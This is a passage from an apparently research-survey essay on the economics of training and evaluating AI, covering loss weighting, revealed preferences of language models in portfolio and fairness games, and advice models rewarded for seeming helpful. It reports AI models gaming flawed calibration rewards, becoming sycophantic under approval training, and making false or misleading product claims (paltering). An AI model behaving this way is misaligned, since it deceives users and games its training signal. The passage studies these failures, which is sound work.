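Unweighted training followed by adjustment had the lower average loss in all seven comparisons. In every comparison except infiltration, its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training. The last column scores final classifications, giving more weight to correct ones in the emphasised category. The gains on this score are smaller because a better probability often leads to the same decision. The 27% reduction in loss for cats, for example, barely changed which images the network classified as cats.

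The adjustment is essential. When Autor and colleagues did not adjust the unweighted pneumonia predictions, weighted training did better on the weighted loss. Leaving out the adjustment may explain why engineers often find that weights help. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) reports that dropping the weights from a classifier of polarising text cut its score from 0.80 to 0.72, because the classifier collapsed into predicting the most common category. But a calibrated classifier seldom gives a rare category a probability above 50%, so a default cut-off of 50% could cause such a collapse no matter how much the classifier had learned. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) describes a system that used weights of up to 48 and still gained between 0.9 and 6 points from tuning the cut-offs afterwards.

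Evidence from simpler models is mixed. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that correcting for rare outcomes made logistic regressions greatly overestimate patients' risk and did not improve how well they ranked patients by risk. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which analyses retraining only a network's last layer, found that weighting helped when the categories overlapped and hurt when they were far apart. But its unweighted model was not adjusted afterwards, so the paper does not answer the question that Autor and colleagues asked.

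Autor and colleagues infer that the harm grows with the complexity of the problem, because earlier work with only two categories, pneumonia or not, had found effects in the same direction that were economically small. But they did not vary complexity on its own. The cause of the harm is also less certain than the harm itself. Only about 200 of the X-rays used for training showed pneumonia, and giving so few examples 99 times the weight could have made training noisier. Autor and colleagues argue against a related statistical explanation on the grounds that, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment. This argument is weak because unadjusted predictions are bound to score badly on a weighted loss, whatever the network has learned.

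### Gans's separation theorem

The experiments test one set of costs at a time. Gans asks when unweighted training is better for every user, whatever their costs, and describes a classifier by the spread of its calibrated probabilities. An uninformative classifier gives every patient the average risk, and a perfect one gives each patient either 0% or 100%.

Suppose patients' average risk is 30%. One classifier puts half the patients at 10% and half at 50%, while another puts half at 25% and half at 35%. A clinic loses 3 for each untreated case and 2 for each needless treatment, so it should treat anyone whose risk is above 40%. With the first classifier, it treats the patients at 50% and expects to lose 0.65 per patient. With the second, it treats nobody and expects to lose 0.90. Changing the cut-off would not help, because the second classifier has not learned to separate the patients who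 need treatment from the rest. A clinic with different losses might do equally well with either classifier, but none would do better with the second.

Gans then assumes that learning uses scarce resources, namely data, computing time and model size. His central assumption, the diminishing-value condition, is that putting preferences into the loss reduces the benefit of information, and reduces it most for the most informative classifiers. Let H(q) be the lowest expected loss a classifier can achieve when the true probability is q. The condition holds if H under the weighted loss minus H under the unweighted loss is a convex function, one that never bends downwards.

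If this condition holds and one of the two trained classifiers is at least as informative as the other, weighted training produces the narrower spread. It follows that, for anyone who maximises expected utility, training with a proper scoring rule and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good as weighted training (the separation theorem). If learning required no resources, both methods would produce a perfect classifier and perform equally well.

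The condition is easy to violate. For the weighted log loss, Gans shows that it holds only if neither weight is greater than 1. Weights of 1 and 1/99 satisfy it, but 1.98 and 0.02 do not, even though their ratio and optimal reports are the same. The scale matters because a larger loss makes learning more worthwhile relative to its cost. The CIFAR-10 test used a weight of about 9 on cats and had ten categories, while the main theorem allows only two. The theorem therefore supports the reasoning of Autor and colleagues but does not strictly cover their experiments. To check the mechanism, Gans proposes calibrating both classifiers and seeing whether the weighted one has the narrower spread.

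### When users find probabilities costly to use

The theorem assumes that users can turn a probability into the best action without effort. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, despite assurances that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. He therefore adds a cost of attention, taken from the theory of rational inattention, that rises with the amount of information the user must process.

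This can reverse the result. Suppose an unweighted classifier gives risks of 5%, 15%, 60% and 80% equally often, while a weighted one leads the user to only two conclusions, 10% and 70%. A clinic that treats above 40% makes the same decisions with both, so the finer distinctions take up its attention without improving its decisions. In general, as long as users find both classifiers worth using, the weighted one is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the loss in decision quality. A user may also ignore the more informative classifier but use the simpler one.

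Weights can also save users from having to choose a cut-off. In *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), weighted and unweighted models of drug-induced liver injury were equally accurate overall. The unweighted one was slightly better calibrated, but 50% was often a suitable cut-off for the weighted one.

The reversal holds only if nobody can easily simplify the classifier's output. If the designer trains without weights and then shows users a recommendation or a few risk bands, the designer can save users' attention without making the classifier learn less.

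### From classifiers to language models

The argument applies most directly to the classifiers inside language-model products. For example, a moderation model estimates the probability that a draft answer is acceptable, and the system then shows the answer, refuses, tries again or calls a human. Gans recommends training this component with a proper scoring rule and putting the company's policy in the cut-offs. A company that becomes more cautious can then move a cut-off without retraining the model. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for routing court communications, with calibrated probabilities and an option to abstain. The paper does not compare this design with weighted training, so it shows that the design is practical but not that a model trained this way learns more.

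Separation works only if the probabilities are usable, and even a good classifier can produce unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest moderation models gave unreliable confidence estimates. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a moderation model that output only a label had an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5. A model that reasoned before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room for adjustment afterwards. This model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content when the system could wrongly block only 1% of harmless content.

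Scoring rules also work as rewards for models that write their own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward depended only on correctness, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 on questions that require combining several documents. Subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward cut the gap to 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.1%.

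Here too, a reward that suits one task can be wrong for another. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the log score of its stated confidence, giving its best answer with honest confidence earns about −0.07 on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns more, about zero. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still earns about zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models trained on rewards with this flaw learned to exploit it on some questions, while sound rewards were resistant to this.

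It is still conjecture that building preferences into a conversational model makes it learn less about the world. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) point out that the CIFAR test used transformers, the architecture family behind language models, but those transformers were trained to classify photographs with a weighted loss. RLHF changes the average quality of a base model's answers by reweighting those it can already give, so the separation theorem does not apply to it. Gans argues against relying on RLHF when users' aims differ because it makes the answers less varied, and this argument would hold even if the model had learned just as much.

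## Estimating what a model prefers from what it chooses

An economist can also work backwards from a model's choices to an objective that fits them. This method is called revealed preference, and economists use it for people because nobody has written down a person's objective. The economist first tests whether any utility function could have produced the choices, and then estimates one.

### Testing choices for consistency

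Suppose a model has $10 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, it buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. When the prices swap, it buys four of tea and two of coffee. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the model could have bought it and had $2 left for more. If the model always prefers more to less, no utility function fits both choices. If a set of choices contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, at least one utility function fits them all.

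Chen and colleagues used budget tasks of this kind in their 2023 experiment, in which a GPT model scored higher than human subjects. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that language models can be highly consistent.

Consistent preferences matter to anyone who delegates decisions to a model. A model that preferred fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with its original fund and less money.

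A model may also choose inconsistently because it misunderstood the task. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, therefore gave nine models from 2023 a competence test before estimating their preferences. For gambles, they checked whether a model switched sensibly from the gamble to a guaranteed sum as that sum rose. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed.

### Reading utilities from a model's scores

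Consistent choices usually fit many utility functions, so economists pick a formula with a few parameters and estimate its parameters from the choices. People also choose differently between the same options on different occasions. The random utility model allows for this by adding a random term to each option's utility and assuming that the person picks the option with the highest total.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this describes exactly how a language model picks its next token, meaning a word or fragment of a word. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token i has score u(i), the model picks it with probability

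P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The same probabilities result from adding an independent random term, τ × ε, to each score and picking the highest total, provided that ε follows a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. This is the logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed for human choices. With people, economists have to infer the utilities from the choices. With a model whose weights are public, they can read the scores directly. If A's score exceeds B's by 2 at a temperature of 1, the model favours A by about 7.4 to 1.

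This equivalence is a mathematical identity, so it does not show that the scores express preferences. The same formula describes how a model answers a multiple-choice history question. The scores also combine the base model's tendencies with the learned reward, two terms that the RLHF formula separates. A model might favour a cautious investment because raters preferred cautious answers or because cautious choices were common in its training text.

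### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to make a series of choices between two portfolios, each described by its expected annual return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for each answer directly. For the five proprietary models, they generally asked each question many times and used the frequency of each answer.

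They assumed that a portfolio with return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, has utility

V = μ − b × (σ² + μ²).

A positive b means the model is risk-averse, and a b of zero means its utility depends only on the expected return. The gap between two portfolios' scores is k times the gap between their utilities, so k measures how strongly choices respond to utility.

A portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10% has a utility of 6 − 136b, and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30% has a utility of 12 − 1,044b. A model whose b is below about 0.0066 should therefore favour the riskier portfolio. Qwen3 8B, with b = 0.0031, should pick the riskier portfolio about 73% of the time. Ministral 3, with b = 0.0114, favours the safer one, but its k is so low that it should still pick the riskier one about 40% of the time.

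Those two models had the lowest and highest estimates of b, and all twelve were risk-averse. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Cycles were rare. When a model ranked A above B and B above C, it also ranked A above C at least 95% of the time. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 86%.

The formula is only an approximation. It explained 89–98% of the variation in the public models' score gaps on the menus chosen to make the estimates precise, but 48–71% on menus drawn at random. The estimates of b still changed little.

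### Position, added options and context

Invariance means that a choice does not depend on how the options are presented. Buchanan and Foster tested this by offering twelve models a choice between two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A model that ignored the labels would give each a probability of 50%. Nine of the twelve gave one label an average probability of more than 95%.

To estimate b despite this bias, they presented every menu in both orders. If a portfolio leads by 3 points when listed first and by 1 when listed second, its underlying lead is 2, and being listed first adds 1.

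Whoever sets the order of the options can influence a model's close decisions. When the seven public models had to trade return against risk, they picked the same position in both orders in 14% of cases, so position rather than content settled those choices. The share rose to 42% when the formula rated the two portfolios equal, and fell to zero when one was clearly better. These results, from Buchanan and Foster's appendix, contradict their argument that position has no economic consequence because it decides only between identical portfolios.

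Under logit choice, adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a portfolio that was worse than the other two. The table gives each model's scores on the two tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Released | Risk aversion b | Strength of response k | Identical options | Independence |
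|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2025 | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 0.005 | 0.162 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2025 | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
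| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2025 | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

GPT-4o's independence score of 0.301 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 5.6. For example, a model might choose a safe fund over a risky one by 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. If adding a fund that nobody should want changed those odds by that factor, the safe fund's share of the choices between those two would become 94% or 35%, depending on the direction of the shift.

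The independence scores are a poor guide to which model has the most stable preferences. The same shift in utility changes the odds more when k is large, so a model that responds strongly to utility gets a lower score. Among the seven public models, those with a higher k almost always have lower scores, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is an exception.

These failures show that a portfolio's utility isn't fixed across menus, but they don't refute the logit formula. Within any one menu, the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores, so independence holds automatically. But adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, and the model recomputes all its scores. Utilities estimated from pairs can still predict fairly well which of two portfolios a model will favour, unless the choice is close. They are much less reliable for predicting how often the model will choose each portfolio from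 a longer list.

The wording of the question also affects the estimate. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact list, Ministral 3's b fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried. When four of the smaller models were allowed to reason before answering, b rose in two and fell in the other two, and position bias became stronger in all four.

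More capable models are also sensitive to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked twelve models to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Five were recent releases (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus), and the rest were Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models from 2025. Calling the purchase a treat instead of an ordinary one raised premium choices by 248%. That may be good service, since a customer who wants a treat may want higher quality. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify because the customer could keep any unspent balance either way.

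Even so, all ten models whose scores Sun and colleagues could analyse were less likely to choose the premium version when its price was higher and more likely to choose it when its quality was higher. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price cut premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44 points.

A model can respond sensibly to prices, returns and risks in one format and still change its choices when the format changes, which helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether models have stable preferences. Cook and colleagues contrast the 2023 evidence of consistency with work that questions how reliable such evaluations are, including *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell.

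### Fairness in allocation games

Cook and colleagues, most of them Federal Reserve economists, studied how ten models with public weights, released in 2024 and 2025, share money. In their version of the dictator game, a model offers another player a share of a pot. If the other player accepts, they divide the pot as proposed, and if they refuse, the model keeps everything. A self-interested player should therefore offer nothing. As a check, the researchers also ran a game in which the other player chooses which of the two shares to take, which makes an even split the best strategy. The models they tested offered close to half.

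Most models also offered close to half in the dictator game, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick offered little. The size of the pot made almost no difference, but the model's role could matter a great deal. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when advising a player, but offered about 46% when it was the player.

To turn the offers into preferences, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If player i receives x_i and player j receives x_j, then

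U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0).

The parameter α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. When a player who is already ahead takes a dollar from the other, the player gains $1 and the gap widens by $2. The player will therefore take the dollar only if β is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the player prefers an even split.

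In this notation, Cook and colleagues' estimates of β run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for every model they could estimate except Maverick, whose β is 0.17. Their estimates of α run from 1.1 to 3.3. For people, they cite values between 0.4 and 0.5 for both parameters, from an analysis of many earlier experiments. They conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people.

The offers support a β above 0.5 but cannot establish how far above. Utility rises at the rate 2β − 1 as an offer increases towards half, then falls at the rate 1 + 2α beyond half. The random part of the model divides both rates by a third parameter, s. The offers determine only the two resulting ratios, so many combinations of the three parameters fit equally well. For Phi-4, the published estimates (β = 1.48, α = 1.82, s = 0.31) predict the same offers as β = 0.92, α = 0.49 and s = 0.13, where envy (α) is no stronger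 than in people.

Envy is easier to measure when a player has to respond to an unfair offer. Ross and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, and found that models generally showed more guilt and less envy than people.

Preferences for fairness also depended on the story around the game. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides what discount to offer a buyer. The payoffs had the same structure, but offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The models' written reasoning suggests that the new story made them rely less on the academic literature on such games, which they had often cited in the original game. But people do not usually regard refusing a discount as unfair, so the new story may also have changed which social norm applied.

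The researchers could also shift offers without changing the prompt, using control vectors. To build each vector, they ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model played tended to push its offers towards zero, and subtracting it tended to push them towards half. Vectors built from the currency version also worked on the original game. At extreme settings, the vectors moved even Gemma 3 towards an equal split.

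Patience was harder to estimate. In a second task, a model received a series of daily wage offers and had to decide when to accept one permanently. The smallest model accepted almost every offer. Average estimates of the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow, ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across models, and estimates for the same model also varied widely. The prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income, so the only reason to discount future pay was a stated chance of dying. The low estimates may therefore reflect mistakes in solving the problem more than impatience.

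### Training a model on a chosen utility function

A stronger test of the economic approach is to change a model's objective and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a target value of b, calculated the score gap it implied for each pair of portfolios, and trained the model to match those gaps. On new menus, a model trained towards b = 0.0001 had an estimated b of 0.000087, and one trained towards 0.0045 had an estimate of 0.00456.

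Training a model to have a risk attitude did not by itself make its choices stable. When training aimed only at the score gaps, the two models came close to their targets but scored just 0.36 and 0.59 for independence. Buchanan and Foster had to add separate penalties for being swayed by position and by irrelevant options, which raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.80. The new menus had the same format as the training examples, so the result does not show that the model would be equally cautious about loans or insurance.

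Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested whether a trained objective carries over to other tasks. They started with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for human subjects, and it barely responded to changes in the payoffs. But two reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

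They trained one copy of GPT-4o on a self-interested utility function, which is simply the player's own expected payoff. They trained another on a Kantian one:

The model's utility is U = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff, given what the other player is likely to do) + κ × (payoff if the other player followed the same strategy), so a higher κ puts more weight on the second payoff.

Suppose two players move at the same time. Each gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. If each expects the other to cooperate with a probability of 30%, cooperating yields 26.5 points on average and defecting yields 44.5, so a self-interested player defects. A Kantian player also considers what would happen if both made the same choice. With κ set to 0.5, the Kantian player gives that payoff and the expected payoff equal weight. Cooperating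 is then worth the average of 26.5 and 65, or 45.75, and defecting is worth the average of 44.5 and 25, or 34.75, so the Kantian player cooperates.

Each copy learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas, each with the calculation written out. Lu and colleagues then estimated both copies' preferences from three games, two of which were not in the training data. The Kantian copy had a κ of 0.41, up from 0.05 before training and close to its target. The self-interested copy had a κ of 0.17, although its target was zero.

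The self-interested copy's choices show that the transfer was incomplete. As second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated, as the theory predicts. But in a trust game it returned money to an investor 55% of the time, although keeping everything would have paid more. It also refused the most unequal offers in an ultimatum game, even though refusing left it with 10 points instead of 15.

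Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices. Two copies of the same model, each with a cost of 1 per unit, sold competing products for 300 rounds. Under the study's demand formula, two self-interested sellers in a single round would charge 1.473, the Nash equilibrium price, while a monopolist running both firms would charge 1.925. The study used two prompts, one emphasising long-run profit and the other noting that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

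| Model | Prompt emphasising long-run profit | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Kantian | 1.639 | 1.436 |

Training changed prices, but the prompt changed them at least as much. Switching prompts moved each model's average price by 0.20 to 0.31, while the largest difference between models under the same prompt was 0.20.

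The Kantian model's low prices are also the opposite of what its utility function implies. Lu and colleagues regard them as consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt, but the function depends only on the seller's own profit. Two sellers who charge the same price earn most at the monopoly price, so asking "what if we both did this?" should push prices up. With the experiment's demand formula and κ at 0.5, two Kantian sellers in a single round should charge about 1.71. Under both prompts, the Kantian model charged less than that and less than the self-interested model. With only three runs per prompt, the gap between the two models may be partly chance. If it is real, the training may have taught the model a general habit of restraint instead of the calculation in its examples.

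## Advice from a model rewarded for seeming helpful

Lotteries and allocation games test what a model chooses when it makes the decision itself. More often, a model gives advice and a person decides, so the model's objective affects the outcome only through what the advice leads that person to believe.

### The advice game

Immorlica and colleagues model advice as a game in three steps. Nature first draws a state ω, such as whether a laptop is reliable, and the AI knows more about it than the user does. The two then exchange messages, which make up a transcript τ. Finally, the user takes an action a, such as buying the laptop. The user's payoff is u(a, ω) minus the cost of the conversation. The AI's payoff is v(τ, ω), which depends on the conversation and the state but not on the user's action.

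An AI with such a payoff can still be useful. In the simplest example, a user has to pick one of two styles for an email, and each is equally likely to be right. The right style is worth 5 and the wrong one −10. Working out the answer reduces the user's payoff by 4, which leaves 1. Asking an AI that is right 90% of the time reduces it by only 1. If the AI earns a point for naming the right style and nothing otherwise, it reports its best guess, and the user can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. Problems arise when the AI's payoff measures how helpful the conversation seems.

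### True statements that are worth nothing

Suppose a user is choosing between two products. Product A is always worth 0. Product B has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise. The AI knows whether each feature is good or bad, but it cannot lie and can mention only one, because no adviser can pass on everything it knows. Its reward is how much its message raises the user's expected payoff, calculated as if the unmentioned feature were still equally likely to be good or bad.

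Without advice, B is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 on average, so the user buys A. Telling the user about a bad feature does not change that decision, so it earns the AI nothing. Telling the user about a good feature makes B look worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it earns the AI 0.5. So the AI mentions a good feature whenever there is one, which happens in three of the four equally likely cases.

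A rational user who knows this learns only that at least one of the features is good. B is worth 2 in one of the three remaining cases and −1 in the other two, so its average value is zero. The advice is true and persuasive, but the user does no better than if they had bought A without asking.

The result comes from how the AI chooses which feature to mention. Suppose the AI mentions the good feature a fraction q of the time when one feature is good and the other is bad. A user who buys B whenever the AI mentions a good feature then gains 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × q = (1 − q)/2 on average. This gain is zero for the persuasive adviser (q = 1), 0.25 for one that picks a feature at random (q = 0.5), and 0.5 for one that always mentions the bad feature (q = 0).

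Users who take the message at face value can do worse. If B were worth at most 1.5 instead of 2, a good feature would still make it look attractive, but users who bought it on the persuasive adviser's recommendation would lose about 0.17 on average.

### Misstating a preference to get around the AI

In a second example from Immorlica and colleagues, a user delegates writing an email to an AI, knowing that its designers built in a penalty for humour. The email's humour and professionalism each range from 0 to 1, and the user's payoff is y₁ × humour + y₂ × professionalism, where y₁² + y₂² = 1. The AI picks the email that scores highest on the weights the user declares, after subtracting the humour penalty.

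Suppose the user's true weights are 0.79 for humour and 0.61 for professionalism, and the user believes the AI can write only a purely funny email or a purely professional one. The funny email carries a penalty of 0.2. A user who reports the true weights would expect the funny email to score 0.59 and lose to the professional one, which scores 0.61. The user prefers the funny email, so claiming a humour weight above 0.8 seems wise.

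But the AI can also write an email that is fully professional and half funny, with a penalty of 0.35, and one that scores two-thirds on both qualities, with a penalty of 0.25. The example's numbers then give these results:

| Declared weight on humour | Email the AI returns | User's true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Purely professional | 0.61 |
| 0.70 to 0.74 | Professional and half funny | 1.01 |
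| 0.74 to 0.86 | Two-thirds on both | 0.94 |
| Above 0.86 | Purely funny | 0.79 |

A user who exaggerates to 0.9 gets 0.79. Honesty would have brought 0.94, and a slight understatement 1.01. To offset an AI's bias, the user has to know both the bias and the available options. Someone who expects flattery and asks for brutal criticism may also do worse than if they had asked honestly.

### Training on immediate approval

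In real training, a reward for seeming helpful is usually a rating that someone gives before finding out how the advice turned out. If raters like agreement, we would expect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI came close to testing this by accident. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions, and three days later it began to withdraw it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers had found the model slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company launched it because users in trials had rated it favourably. OpenAI had also changed how the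 model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of a shopping adviser, built on Llama 3 8B, before and after training on ratings given straight after each conversation. The ratings came from a larger language model standing in for customers. They varied what the adviser knew about the feature a customer wanted and recorded how often it claimed the product had that feature.

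| What the adviser knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Unlike the adviser in the theoretical example, this one could lie, and training on approval made false claims far more common. The training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8%. Paltering became more harmful too, with the associated loss to the customer rising from 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale where the best purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1.

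### Ratings given after the outcome

The advice game suggests one remedy, making the AI's reward depend on what happens after the conversation. If the AI's reward in the product example were the user's actual payoff, it would mention a bad feature whenever there was one, and its advice would be worth 0.5.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this by simulating the customer's purchase and its result and showing both to the rater before the rating, so that the AI gains nothing by raising false hopes. They tested two advisers on 200 people and gave each person a requirement, such as an 8K screen. Participants questioned an adviser, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. A participant's payoff was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for the cheapest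 suitable one.

| Average result | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Participant's payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two advisers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

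Whether advice helped someone is harder to measure than whether a screen has 8K resolution. The results of career advice, for example, may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Early ratings can also mislead about longer-term effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood more than one that avoided it, but this benefit shrank with repeated sessions, and the AI did not improve their longer-term wellbeing.

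### Where in training flattery appears

These experiments used rewards chosen to capture immediate satisfaction, so they don't establish whether ordinary preference training is the main source of flattery. Shapira and colleagues derive that preference training makes a model agree more with a mistaken user exactly when the average of exp(r/λ), in the notation of the RLHF formula, is higher among answers that agree with the user than among answers that correct the user. The size of the change also depends on how often the base model already agrees, as in the earlier example of the honest and flattering answers.

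In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. The developers had pretrained these models, fine-tuned them on example conversations, and then applied preference training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued back. Another measured how often it endorsed the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third covered social flattery, such as validating a user whom others judged to be in the wrong.

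| Test and model | Pretrained | After example conversations | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Endorses opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Endorses opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
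| Endorses opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social flattery: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social flattery: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social flattery: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the flattery was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so human approval may have shaped the examples indirectly. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so preference training did reward flattery even though it often failed to increase it.

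Studies also disagree because they measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families. They measured how strongly a model favoured its own answer over the user's suggestion, in log-odds, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. If a suggestion always reduces the lead by 1.5, a model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 4 keeps it, although both give the suggestion the same weight. Training after pretraining multiplied typical leads by between two and twenty, so models could look more independent while still giving users' suggestions as much weight as before.

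Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt, but these models mostly did not back down in conversation. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", they usually kept their correct answers, while released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in. The pretrained models in the table above may have backed down more often because users there went on to give reasons and citations. Backing down had already appeared after training on example conversations. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

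An economist therefore cannot conclude from a flattering answer that the model's reward favoured flattery. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that flattery can be the best policy even when agreement earns no reward. In their theory, a company wants its model to look as reliable as advertised, and users check some of its answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy shifts some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers at the same rate, the best policy exaggerates how far answers differ from those beliefs.

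### How people use slanted advice

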